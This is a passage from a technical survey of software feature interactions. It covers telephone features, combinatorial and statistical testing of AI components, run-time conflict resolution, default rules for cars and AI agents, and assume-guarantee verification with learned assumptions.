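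This arrangement addressed two weaknesses of formal methods. The traces referred to the source code, so engineers could relate a violation to the code they had to fix. Engineers could also repeat the checks whenever the code changed, which matters because a new feature can invalidate old results.

According to *Software Model Checking in Practice*, a study of another Lucent product, the software in this and similar early projects came to at most a few thousand lines each. The researchers compare such work to unit testing, in which engineers examine one small, critical piece of a program. They then applied model checking to a much larger program, the call-processing library that ran on all of Lucent's base stations for CDMA, a mobile telephone standard.

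### The verdict of 2003

In their review of the field, Calder and colleagues found that most studies had run a very limited set of experiments and had tested interactions that researchers already knew about, even though the goal was to find new ones. They named PathStar as an exception. They rejected the pessimistic conclusion that "we have failed thus far" as too simple, because formal methods had made the problem much better understood and the two contests had revealed some unexpected interactions. They also suspected that companies were using some of the research without saying so, since competition made them reluctant to discuss their methods.

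That last point is a guess, and it doesn't settle the central question. A tool that finds 90% of the interactions on a known list may find far fewer unlisted ones, especially if its designers had the list in mind. The contests reduced this problem by giving all entrants the same unfamiliar task, but the organisers still had to decide what counted as a correct answer.

Eleven years later, researchers still regarded the problem as unsolved. Apel, Atlee, Zave and the other organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar *Feature Interactions* (2014) called it "a major threat to modularity".

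### Covering many pairs with few tests

Combinatorial testing is a way to test the features in the running system without a separate test for each pair. Take three features that can each be on or off. They have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to try every pair of settings:

| Test | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
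| 4 | on | on | off |

The four rows contain off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on for any two features. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. With a hundred features, ten well-chosen configurations can cover all four settings of all 4,950 pairs, because each configuration tests one setting of every pair.

These four tests never turn on all three features together, so they would miss a fault that needs all three. Whether that matters depends on how many conditions real failures require. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined reports of failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Most of the failures needed only one or two conditions, such as a particular setting together with a particular input, and none needed more than six. This supports testing pairs first, then larger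 groups if a failure would be serious. But the study covered only failures that people noticed and reported in ordinary software, so six may not be the limit in other systems.

Fantechi and colleagues discuss a program that includes one line of code only if the customer has selected the undo, logging and locking features. An error in that line can't occur with only two of the three. They argue that engineers don't need to test combinations to find it, since a tool could inspect the source code with all the features switched on.

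A test can also cover a pair of features without detecting their conflict. For example, Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding may both be on throughout a test in which Alice never calls Bob. The tester still has to choose calls that could trigger the conflict and recognise a wrong result.

### When the result is a success rate

The methods so far assume that one bad run is enough to reveal a problem. But a single failure doesn't show that a component has violated a statistical specification. To find out whether a second component makes an AI component worse, the tester has to compare the AI component's success rates with and without the second component.

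Suppose a component succeeds 95% of the time when it works without a certain second component, and 92% of the time when the second component is present. The tester wants an 80% chance of noticing such a drop (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual approximate formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

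where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.95 and 0.92 this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055.

So the tester needs about 1,055 runs with the second component and another 1,055 without it. For an assistant with a hundred optional tools, testing all 4,950 pairs would take more than 5.2 million runs, even if the tester reuses the runs of each tool alone across pairs. At ten cents a run, that would cost over half a million dollars.

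A 5% error rate would also produce about 250 false alarms if no pair interacted. A tester who wanted to limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole study to 5% could use a much stricter threshold for each pair, but would then need about 3,700 runs per pair, or more than 18 million in total.

Larger drops take far fewer runs to detect. A fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 runs per condition. Using the same inputs with and without the second component also reduces the number needed, because the tester can ignore inputs on which the result stays the same. If the second component spoils 4% of the results and fixes 1%, about 430 inputs are enough to detect the same three-point drop, though each has to be run twice.

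Combinatorial testing saves less here than it does for ordinary software. Ten configurations of the hundred tools would need only about 10,550 runs, but each would have about half of the tools on. If one configuration did worse than another, the cause could be a single weak tool or any of more than a thousand pairs. Several small drops could also add up, or a gain from one pair could hide a loss from another. Statisticians have designs that separate such effects, but these need more configurations and usually assume that few pairs interact.

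A filter that left one pair in ten would reduce the 5.2 million runs to about 520,000. Filtering was a convenience for telephone engineers, whose programs could compare 66 pairs instantly, but it matters far more when each comparison requires a thousand runs.

### Filters that need no formal specification

Kolberg and Magill's equations require an exact statement of what each service does to a call, and most AI components have no such statement. But engineers can often find likely conflicts with less exact information. Kästner and colleagues recommend listing the resources that each component uses or controls. In a smart home, for example, a switch may cut the power to a heater that another component is trying to run. The same check works for AI models because an engineer can see that two agents write to the same file or spend from the same budget without knowing how either makes its decisions.

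Engineers can also compare components' goals. A component that cools a room and one that heats it have conflicting goals, even if nobody has defined a comfortable temperature. For AI components, a short description of each one's purpose may be enough to flag a pair, such as a model that shortens replies to customers and another that adds legal warnings. A reviewer can see the tension at once, but would need tests to find out how often the warnings disappear.

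A third filter uses the order of processing. An engineer can flag any pair in which one component changes something that the other reads or changes, as with the weather and smiley plugins. This also works for a chain of language models, but it may flag most pairs when every model reads the same conversation.

Software can help find these connections. *Exploring feature interactions without specifications* (2018) introduced VarXplorer, a tool that runs a program and draws a graph of how its features affect each other's control and data flow, including which features suppress or require others. In an experiment with 24 people, those who used the graphs identified suspicious interactions more than three times faster. A similar graph could show where one model's output reaches another through the ordinary code that connects them, but not whether that output makes the second model less accurate.

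Kästner and colleagues are cautious about how far such reasoning can go with machine-learned components. They expect it to work best where models affect each other through shared resources or their physical surroundings, and think careful system design may be more promising. They also suggest testing behaviour that should hold whatever else is installed. For example, a self-driving car should recognise an obvious traffic light regardless of its other components. Such easy cases need fewer test runs, because a component that almost always succeeds gives less variable results. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 99.5% to 96.5% takes about 340 runs per condition, a third of the number needed to detect an equal fall from 95%.

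The interactions a filter misses are harder to find. Kolberg and Magill could reason about the 931 configurations their program discarded, because the services followed definite rules. To check a discarded pair of AI components, a tester would have to run the thousand or so tests that the filter was meant to avoid, so in practice the tester could check only a random sample of the discarded pairs.

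## Preventing and resolving interactions while a system runs

Some interactions will get past every filter and test, so engineers also design systems to cope with conflicts as they happen. They can limit how components affect each other, or provide a resolution, a choice of what the system does when two components conflict. Calder and colleagues saw clear advantages in handling conflicts during the call. This approach works on the real network instead of a model, and a company can release a feature without testing it against all the others. But a running network has to act at once, often with little information, whereas a designer who finds a conflict before release can rewrite the features.

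### Keeping components apart

The simplest precaution is isolation. Kästner and colleagues explain that an Android app generally cannot read another app's files, internal state or screen output. Apps communicate through channels controlled by the operating system, which can block a message, for example when an app without the right permission tries to make a phone call. The blogging software WordPress lets plugins change particular parts of a page, such as the post or the header links, so two plugins that change different parts don't interfere.

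A designer can isolate components without knowing what each one does, but has to decide which effects to keep apart and which channels to leave open. The remaining conflicts occur in the open channels. The weather and smiley plugins still conflict because both change the text of the post. Skype and the baby monitor both relied on the phone's calling function, so keeping their files separate didn't prevent their conflict. Closing more channels would also block wanted interactions.

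### One call through a fixed order of features

When several features have to act on the same call, the system can set the order they act in. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived a design that does this, Distributed Feature Composition, in December 1996. Each feature is a separate program called a box. For every call, a router links the boxes into a chain between the two phones. A box has no information about which other boxes are in the chain, and it passes signals through unchanged when its feature has nothing to do.

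Suppose Alice, who screens her outgoing calls, dials Bob. Bob has three features for incoming calls: call blocking, voice mail, and forwarding to Dave when the line is busy.

1. Alice's phone sends out a setup signal containing her number and Bob's. The router directs it to her screening box.
2. Bob's number isn't on Alice's list, so the box sends the signal on. Alice has no other outgoing features, and the router turns to Bob's incoming ones.
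3. The signal passes through the boxes for blocking, voice mail and forwarding, in the order of precedence that the designers set, and reaches Bob's phone.
4. Bob is already on a call. A busy signal travels back along the chain and reaches the forwarding box first, because that box is nearest to his phone.
5. The forwarding box absorbs the busy signal and sends a new setup signal with Dave's number. The router adds any incoming features that Dave has, and his phone rings.

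The voice mail box never receives the busy signal, so it doesn't compete with forwarding. But it is still in the chain and can take a message if Dave doesn't answer. In one of the faulty systems Zave describes, forwarding a call switched voice mail off, and the caller could not leave a message.

The position of the blocking box also matters. Zave's call blocking plays a ringing tone to an unwelcome caller without ringing any phone. If voice mail comes before blocking in the chain, it treats the blocked call as unanswered and invites the caller to leave a message. Putting blocking first prevents this, because the call never reaches voice mail.

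Designers who add a feature don't have to rewrite the others, but they need to know enough about the features to choose a good place for it in the order. Sometimes no order is good enough. A beep followed by delayed forwarding, for example, still needs its own code. Alice's screening also still clashes with Bob's forwarding to Carol, because Alice's box approves the call before the forwarding box substitutes Carol's number.

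AT&T used the design commercially. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a history of the project on Zave's website, the team delivered eleven advanced features for a customer trial of CallVantage, an internet telephone service, within two months of starting. The service later had 100,000 customers. The team then built AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which carried millions of user minutes each working day. No other team built the same features by another method, so the inventors' skill may explain the speed as much as the architecture does.

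### Trying out the responses

A feature manager is a program that intercepts messages between the features and the network. The international standard for the Intelligent Network included a basic one, which only kept certain services from being active in the same part of a call. Some researchers gave the manager a table of which pairs of features could act together, but someone has to fill in that table for every pair.

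Tsang and Magill (1998), in *Learning to detect and avoid run-time feature interactions in intelligent networks*, considered networks where no single organisation was likely to have every service's specification. According to Calder and colleagues, Tsang and Magill ran each feature alone in a closed environment, recorded its behaviour, and gave the records to the manager for use during live calls.

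Dave Marples and Evan Magill wanted to do without tables or recordings. Marples, Magill and Smith (1995), in *An Infrastructure for Feature Interaction Resolution in a Multiple Service Environment*, borrowed the idea of a transaction from databases, where a program prepares a set of changes and then either makes them all permanent or discards them. In their scheme, features propose responses to an event, and the manager accepts or rejects them. Marples and Magill (1998), in *The Use of Rollback to Prevent Incorrect Operation of Features*, relied on rollback, which returns a program to an earlier state. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, sets out the steps. Applied to Carol's call to Bob's busy line, where Bob has both call waiting and forwarding to Dave, they would be roughly these:

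1. The manager intercepts the busy message and holds it.
2. It makes a copy of each feature, so that it can restore the features later, and passes the message to all of them.
3. Call waiting responds with "sound the beep" and forwarding with "ring Dave". The manager assumes that there is an interaction because it has received more than one response.
4. It feeds "sound the beep" to copies of the features, in case this sets off further responses, and continues until there are none. Nobody hears a beep yet, because the manager hasn't sent the message to Bob's phone.
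5. It rolls the features back to where they were after step 3 and does the same with "ring Dave".
6. It now has a tree with a branch for each possible course of events. It chooses one branch and commits to it by sending the messages to the phones.

In the 1998 version, the manager chose by precedence, so if forwarding ranked higher, Dave's phone would ring. Marples later had the manager check whether the same conflict had occurred before and, if not, show the branches to a human operator. That could produce a better choice, but Carol would have to wait. Reiff-Marganiec replaced the operator with general rules that remove duplicate branches, favour those that satisfy the most features, and then apply priorities.

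The method doesn't require knowledge of how a feature works inside, so it can handle a competitor's feature or an old program that is too risky to change. But the manager must be able to delay and block every message and to reset the features. The features must also have no effects outside the system, apart from a few known ones such as changing the status of a line. Marples's version assumed a central point from which the manager could observe every call, which an office exchange has but the public network doesn't. The tree can grow quickly, since three possible responses at each of five steps give 3⁵ = 243 branches. The method also misses conflicts in which one feature prevents another's trigger from occurring, because the second feature then makes no response to compare.

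### Letting features negotiate

Some researchers gave each feature a software agent (an ordinary program, not a language model) to negotiate for it. The agents exchanged proposals until they found an outcome that met everyone's goals. For instance, the agents for Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding might agree to send Alice's call to Bob's voice mail instead of to Carol, which neither feature would have done alone.

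Calder and colleagues distinguish direct bargaining from schemes with a negotiator, which can suggest solutions that worked before, or an arbitrator, which makes the decision. In other systems, agents write their goals on a shared "blackboard", where other agents can change them. One version rated each goal's desirability from 0 to 100, adjusted the ratings during the call and, if there was a conflict, carried out the action with the highest rating.

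Negotiation can find compromises that a fixed order excludes, but the features need a common language for their goals and a way to tell when two goals conflict. This is much of the knowledge that run-time methods were supposed to make unnecessary. Using numbers also creates a problem when the features come from competing companies, because each company has a reason to give its own feature 100. Someone else still has to decide if the agents fail to agree.

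### Why few telephone networks used these methods

In their review, Calder and colleagues could name only two industrial implementations of run-time methods. The Touring Machine, an experimental platform, used negotiation, but they found no conclusive report that it had succeeded. MediaPath, a product from the manufacturer Mitel, used a blackboard. Calder and colleagues also counted roughly one publication on run-time methods for every two on software engineering and four on formal methods, and noticed that the number of conference papers on run-time methods was falling.

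They speculated that this was because designers had so far managed to deal with interactions before release, and because the necessary changes to the network were too expensive. Reiff-Marganiec partly supports the first reason. There were once few features, most came from the company that had made the base system, and experienced designers could spot the conflicts themselves. As for the second reason, old networks gave features almost no way to communicate, and every check added work to a system that had to respond immediately. A company would have had to rebuild its exchanges to change this.

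AT&T's experience fits this explanation. The company used Distributed Feature Composition for new internet services, so it did not have to convert an old exchange. Calder and colleagues also expected internet networks to make negotiation easier, because services there could exchange messages directly.

### Dropping the call

Many run-time methods resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defended this choice by saying that "a single call is very cheap". They argued that a dropped call annoys people at most, while searching for a better resolution takes time and may produce a result that confuses users anyway.

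This is reasonable if conflicts are rare and spread evenly. If one call in a thousand had a conflict, someone who makes ten calls a day would lose three or four calls a year. But the same pair of features causes the same conflict each time. If Bob had both call waiting and call forwarding, the network would drop every call that reached his busy line, and Carol could not get through by redialling. Bob would have paid for two features and received worse service than a customer with neither, whose callers at least hear a busy tone.

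The remark is about an average call, but a default rule also applies to exceptional calls, such as those to 911, where a mistake can have serious consequences.

### Default rules in cars

Dropping the call is an example of a default resolution, a rule that applies without any knowledge of the particular conflict. Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, developed more selective defaults for cars. They gave each quantity that several features control, such as acceleration or steering, its own resolution module. The features send their requests to the module, which combines them into a command. These are four of the rules:

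| Quantity | Whose requests come first | How the module combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | The driver's, then those of safety features, then the rest | Takes the lowest |
| Steering | The driver's, then those of all features | Takes the average |
| Brake pressure | Those of safety and stability features | Takes the highest, or the average if the car is swaying |
| Warning light | All equally | Shows each in turn, strongest first |

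Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the speed limiter requests −0.5, and the feature that keeps a distance from the car in front requests −2. The last two are safety features, so the module ignores cruise control and takes the lower of their requests, −2. If the driver presses the accelerator, requesting 1.5, the car speeds up. The rule chooses the lowest acceleration within the highest-ranking group that has made a request. Kästner and colleagues summarise it inaccurately as choosing the lowest speed.

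The rules don't name any feature, so an engineer can add a feature without changing them, as long as it controls the same quantities. Bocovich and Atlee studied 24 features, which form 276 pairs, and needed only six rules. They also proved that the modules never issue conflicting commands, but those commands can still be unsafe. If one feature steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and another steers 10 degrees right, averaging the two commands sends the car straight into it. Bocovich and Atlee state that they were testing whether their language could express such rules, not whether these were the right ones for a car.

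*Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee, 2017) later found that rules that resolved a conflict sensibly at one moment could work badly over time. With cruise control set to 100 km/h and a speed limit of 90, the car's speed kept fluctuating because the limiter made a request only when the car was going too fast. Once the car had slowed, cruise control was the only feature making a request, so the car sped up again. The speed was much steadier when the limiter set a permanent upper bound instead.

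The researchers tested 15 features in a driving simulator, with resolution modules for speed, steering and warnings. The speed and steering modules could not work independently, because a speed that is safe on a straight road may be too fast for a bend. The speed module therefore received the next steering angle before it chose an acceleration. The researchers limited the car's sideways acceleration, which is v²/r for speed v and bend radius r, to 1.176 metres per second squared. This allows about 87 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 metres. In one test the car entered a bend too fast and exceeded the limit, and the speed module then slowed it down. The researchers chose these scenarios themselves, so the results are evidence of smoother driving in a simulator and don't measure safety on the road.

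Other defaults leave the decision to a person. When several Android apps can play a video, the phone asks the user which one to open. This works if somebody is there, understands the question and can answer in time. The baby monitor's call failed because nobody could answer such a question in time.

A default can also be learned. Kästner and colleagues point out that the last model in their image-captioning system works as a resolution module, because it chooses among sentences that another model generated from a list of detected objects. With enough training data, it could learn which combinations of detected objects and sentences are unreliable. But engineers could then measure only how often it succeeds, and could not prove about it what Bocovich and Atlee proved about their modules.

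### What a good default requires

Kästner and colleagues note that default rules are hard to transfer from one field to another because each rule depends on knowledge of its own field.

There has to be a safe direction that everyone affected agrees on. Zibaeenejad and colleagues chose the lowest acceleration because slower is more likely to be safe in a car. Slower is not always safer, though, since a burning metro train must not stop in a tunnel. Because steering has no safe direction, the rule for it is an average, and that average can be dangerous.

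Stopping also has to be cheap. Let C be the cost of stopping, q the probability that carrying on would cause harm, and H the size of that harm. On average, stopping is better if

C < q × H.

A default has to apply before anyone knows q or H in a given case, so C must nearly always be small. A dropped call usually meets this condition, unless it is an emergency call.

Finally, the system must be able to undo its actions, or the people affected must be able to tolerate the results. A dropped call, for example, leaves the caller where they started. Marples and Magill's manager could undo its trials because it tried the responses on copies before sending anything to the phones.

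Some car features already make these conditions hard to meet. Changing lanes and parking take many steps, and a car that stops partway through a lane change may be across two lanes. Zibaeenejad and colleagues therefore treated these manoeuvres as tasks. Before a task starts, it needs permission from every module it will affect, and those modules then ignore most other requests until it ends. The driver or an emergency feature can still abort the task, but the task feature then leaves the car where it is, and the driver and the other features have to deal with the situation. The researchers planned to try making the feature finish or undo the manoeuvre instead.

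### An agent stopped halfway

An AI agent that pays a company's bills has the same difficulty. Suppose it moves 10,000 from a savings account, pays a supplier 6,000 and is about to pay 4,000 in tax. A second component, which limits daily spending, flags the tax payment, and the system's default is to stop.

Spending less can be risky because the tax office charges a penalty for late payment. Choosing the lowest requested amount can also cause problems. If one component requests 6,000 for the supplier and another requests 5,400, the supplier may treat the bill as unpaid if it receives the smaller sum. Stopping can also cost more than it saves. For example, it might lead to 2,000 in penalties and staff time to avoid a 1% chance of losing 50,000, which is an expected loss of only 500. Resetting the agent does not recover a payment that the supplier has already received.

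The designers could require permission for the whole chain before the first payment, as for a lane change, so that the spending limit would block the chain before any money was spent. They could also put the payments that are hardest to recover last. Neither precaution helps if the reason to stop arises only after money has left the account.

File changes are easier to reverse. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in 40 files of a program and stops after 17. The program will probably not run, because the other 23 files still use the old name, so stopping partway is worse than finishing or never starting. But if the agent was working on a separate copy, the system can easily delete the copy and leave the original program intact. A default of "stop and discard the copy" meets all three conditions.

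An agent working on a copy of the files no longer meets these conditions once its effects spread beyond the copy. It may have sent an e-mail or deleted a customer's records, or another agent may have read the half-changed files and acted on them. Reiff-Marganiec stated the same limitation for telephone features, which had to have almost no outside effects, a requirement few useful agents would meet.

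A manager for AI agents could use Marples and Magill's method and try several actions on copies before committing to one. When a system cannot copy a feature directly, Reiff-Marganiec suggests resetting it and replaying the earlier messages. This may fail with a language model, which usually chooses its words partly at random and can respond differently to the same messages. The manager would have to store the original responses and restore them.

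When a monitor blocks an agent's forbidden action, the system must also deal with the steps the agent has already taken. In a car, the driver can take over after an aborted lane change, but an agent that works overnight may have nobody watching it. Its designers would have to mark in advance the points where each task can safely stop, which requires knowing the task in detail.

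## Proving a property of the whole from its parts

A default resolution limits the damage when components conflict, but sometimes engineers want a proof that a particular failure cannot happen. Model checking can provide one, although the whole system soon has too many states to search, a problem called state explosion. With assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers try to prove the same thing by checking the parts separately.

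The tax modules were easy to check separately because each ran once and passed its result on. This is harder for two programs that keep exchanging messages. Whether one behaves correctly may depend on the other's earlier replies, so a claim about either program has to include a condition on its surroundings.

*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) presented an early method of this kind for programs that communicate only through messages. It described each program by a pair of assertions, modelled on the conditions programmers wrote for the start and end of an ordinary program. Cliff Jones published a related method for parallel programs in 1983. Abadi and Lamport, in *Open Systems in TLA* (1994), credit Amir Pnueli with first writing such specifications in temporal logic, which can express that something is always true or eventually becomes true. The approach is also called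 "rely-guarantee" or "assumption-commitment".

### The triple and the basic rule

The standard notation is a triple,

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩,

where M is a component, A is an assumption about its surroundings and P is the property it guarantees. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. In symbols, for all surroundings E,

if E ∥ M ⊨ A, then E ∥ M ⊨ P.

The sign ∥ stands for parallel composition, in which two components perform their shared actions together and all other actions independently. A and P together form a contract for M.

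The simplest proof rule for two components has two premises. From

⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩

an engineer may conclude

⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩.

The assumption "true" always holds, so M2 must satisfy A in any environment, and the pair then satisfies P in any environment.

The rule works because M1 and M2 both take part in every run of the combined system. M2 satisfies A in any environment, so every run satisfies A. M1 guarantees P in any system that satisfies A, so the combined system satisfies P.

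A good assumption can greatly reduce the number of states to check. If M1 and M2 have 1,000 states each, the combined system may have a million. If A can be written with ten states, checking M1 together with A involves about 10,000 states, and checking M2 against A involves about 10,000 more, ignoring a small factor for the property.

An engineer can in principle use the rule to prove any safety property that is true of the pair, because M2 itself can always serve as the assumption. But checking M1 together with M2 means checking the whole system, which the rule was meant to avoid. A useful assumption has to leave out most of what M2 does while keeping whatever M1 depends on.

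### A channel in two parts

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, work through a communication channel with two components. Input accepts an item, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the item, produces an output and acknowledges it. Each then starts again:

- Input: input → send → ack
- Output: send → output → ack

The two components perform "send" and "ack" together. The required property, called Order, is that inputs and outputs alternate, with an input first.

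Input can't guarantee Order alone. If its surroundings acknowledged an item without producing an output, Input would accept a second item, and two inputs would occur in a row. The proof therefore needs an assumption about the surroundings, and a machine with two states is enough:

| State of A | Allowed actions | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ack (stay in 0), send (go to 1) | output |
| 1 | output (go to 0), send (go to 0) | ack |

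The premise ⟨A⟩ Input ⟨Order⟩ holds for the following reasons:

1. Input accepts an item. A is in state 0, so no output can occur yet.
2. Input sends the item, and A moves to state 1. Input is now waiting for an acknowledgement, which A forbids, and Input can't send again while it waits. Only an output can happen next.
3. The output occurs and A returns to state 0, which rules out a second output.
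4. The acknowledgement arrives and Input is back where it started, after one input and one output.

The other premise, ⟨true⟩ Output ⟨A⟩, is easy to check because Output can only repeat the sequence send, output, ack, which A allows. The rule then implies that the whole channel satisfies Order.

The combined system reaches only four states, so a channel this small doesn't need a proof rule. But if someone replaces Output, the first result still holds, and the engineer has to check only that the new version satisfies A, without rechecking Input.

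### When each part relies on the other

In the channel proof, Output satisfied A unconditionally. Often, though, each component behaves well only if the other does. Using each component's guarantee as the assumption in the other's proof is circular, but it is sometimes valid.

Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0. The second guarantees the same with the variables exchanged. Induction over the steps proves that both variables stay at 0. If they have been 0 up to some step, whichever process moves next copies a 0.

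Now suppose the promise is that each variable eventually equals 1. If d eventually becomes 1, the first process will copy that value into c, and if c eventually becomes 1, the second process will copy it into d. Both processes satisfy their conditional promises, yet both variables remain 0 forever. The induction does not apply here because no particular step breaks the promise. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

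Circular reasoning works best with safety properties, because a run can violate them only at a definite step. If each process keeps its guarantee until after the other has broken its own, neither can be the first to fail. Abadi and Lamport include this condition in their definition of a contract. If the assumption E holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee M must hold for the first n + 1. A plain "E implies M" would be too weak, because a component that broke M first would still satisfy the implication if its environment later violated E.

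*Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses induction on the number of messages to prove safety properties. Proofs of liveness properties, which promise that something eventually happens, need some other source of progress, and the paper handles them much as programmers prove that an ordinary program will finish.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) applies circular reasoning to a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and another subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Starting from 12 and 18, they bring both numbers to 6. A programmer could change the first process to copy b into a private variable and subtract later. This is safe only if b doesn't change while a is larger than b. Otherwise the process might read b as 6, b might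 drop to 4, and the process would subtract the outdated 6. The second process changes b only when b is larger, so it meets the condition, and the first process meets the matching condition for a. Each proof needs only this fact about the other process, not the rest of its code.

Even safety properties require care when components act together. In *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe two identical components that repeatedly perform the actions a and b jointly, in either order. The property requires a to come first each time. Each component passes its check if its partner is assumed to have the property, because such a partner never starts with b. But neither component actually blocks b from coming first, so together they can start with it, and that one shared action breaks both guarantees at once. The researchers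 repaired the proof rule by adding a check that no sequence of actions violates both assumptions.

Circular rules may be less important than they look. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) showed that circular and non-circular proofs can each be converted straightforwardly into the other. In the NASA experiments that Păsăreanu and colleagues report, a circular rule generally performed no better than the basic one.

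### Why features escape the rule

The proof of the basic rule relied on the fact that if every action that doesn't involve M1 is deleted from a run of the parallel composition M1 ∥ M2, the result is a run that M1 could already perform. M2 can prevent M1 from doing something by blocking a shared action, but it can't give M1 any new behaviour. So if M1 satisfies a safety property in every environment, M1 ∥ M2 satisfies it too.

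This argument doesn't apply to features because they are non-monotonic. Call forwarding, for example, adds behavior to the base system that no proof about the old system covers. Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2001), in *Modular Verification of Collaboration-Based Software Designs*, remark that most methods for checking modules separately "betray their hardware roots". These methods assume that modules run in parallel, as circuits do, but many software features take control in turn.

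Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2002), in *Verifying Cross-Cutting Features as Open Systems*, developed a replacement for the usual rules. They treat a feature as a state machine that takes over from the existing system at one state and hands control back at another. Take the earlier e-mail example, in which an encrypted message must never go out in plain text. The method has three steps:

1. A model checker verifies the encryption feature and records which conditions hold at the states where another feature could be attached.
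2. When someone adds forwarding, the checker assumes the recorded conditions at the point where forwarding hands control back, and works out what then holds at the point where it takes over.
3. If these results agree with the recorded conditions, the encryption property survives. The checker has examined only the new feature.

The forwarding feature's description doesn't mention encryption. Treating "encrypted" as either true or false could give a wrong answer, so Li and colleagues allow a third value, "unknown".

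They tried the method on an e-mail system that Robert Hall of AT&T had already analysed through laborious simulation. It found all ten of the known interactions they looked for. Their earlier method, which lacked the third value and related changes, had found three of them. In one case, a remailer removes the sender's name from a message, but the message carries the sender's digital signature, which reveals who wrote it.

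Designers can also arrange features so that the ordinary rule applies. In Distributed Feature Composition, for example, the feature boxes run in parallel. A new box changes the signals its neighbours receive, so an engineer would have to check again that the neighbours' assumptions hold. But each neighbour's contract would remain true, because it covers all surroundings that meet its assumption.

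### Learning the assumption

Writing the assumptions was the hard part, and for years engineers had to do it by hand. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, set out to apply assume-guarantee reasoning to large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified descriptions of the components.

If an assumption allows too much, M1 may violate P, and if it forbids too much, M2 won't satisfy it, even though M2 may be harmless. The weakest assumption allows exactly those behaviours of M1's surroundings that can't lead M1 to violate P, so M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P if and only if M2 satisfies the weakest assumption. Computing this assumption directly can exhaust the memory if M1 is large.

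*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) describes a way to find the assumption gradually. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for reconstructing an unknown finite-state machine. L* needs a way to check whether the machine accepts a particular sequence of actions and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposal is wrong, L* also needs a sequence that shows the difference. In the paper, a model checker supplies these answers.

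For the channel, where M1 is Input and M2 is Output, learning goes as follows:

1. L* tries single actions. The checker finds that Input keeps to Order if its surroundings perform only "send" or only "ack". An "output" before any input violates Order.
2. From these answers L* builds its first proposal, which allows "send" and "ack" at any time and forbids "output".
3. The checker combines this proposal with Input and finds the run input, send, ack, input. There are two inputs and no output between them, so the proposal allows too much.
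4. L* records that "send" followed directly by "ack" is unacceptable. After more queries, it proposes the two-state assumption in the table above.
5. Input satisfies Order under this assumption and Output satisfies the assumption, so the proof is complete.

The assumption in the table isn't the weakest possible. It forbids the sequence send, send, output, because the second "send" takes it back to state 0. This didn't matter for the original Output, which never accepts two items in a row. But if an engineer installs a version of Output that can accept several items before producing an output, that version violates the assumption, and the checker reports send, send, output as a counterexample.

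The checker then tries that sequence with Input. Input can't send twice without an acknowledgement, so the sequence never occurs in the combined system and can't violate Order there. L* therefore relaxes the assumption. After two more rounds it reaches the weakest assumption, which the new Output satisfies. If the sequence had led Input to violate Order, the checker would have reported a real fault in the channel.

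For finite-state components and safety properties, the process always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. The number of single sequences it tries grows in proportion to

kn² + n log m,

where k is the number of different actions at the interface and m is the length of the longest counterexample. In practice learning often stops early, as it did with the original Output, because a stronger assumption is already good enough.

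### Narrow interfaces

Both k and n in the formula tend to grow with the interface. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a server that lets two clients take turns using a shared resource. Each client can request the resource, receive a grant or a refusal, and cancel its reservation, which makes eight actions for the two clients. When L* used all eight, it learned an assumption with eight states. The property requires only that the two clients never hold the resource together, so requests and refusals don't matter. With the four remaining actions, L* learned an assumption with three states, and the term kn² fell by a factor of more than ten.

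Leaving out too many actions produces false alarms. Suppose L* leaves out the second client's cancellations. The server grants the resource to the second client, receives its cancellation, and then grants the resource to the first. Because the cancellation is missing, the record contains two grants in a row, and both clients seem to hold the resource.

The researchers' program chooses the interface actions automatically. It starts with the actions that appear in the property and adds others only when a counterexample turns out to be false. In a three-user model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, L* with the full interface had reached an assumption of 377 states when it hit the 30-minute limit. With the reduced interface, it finished in 12 seconds with an assumption of eight states.

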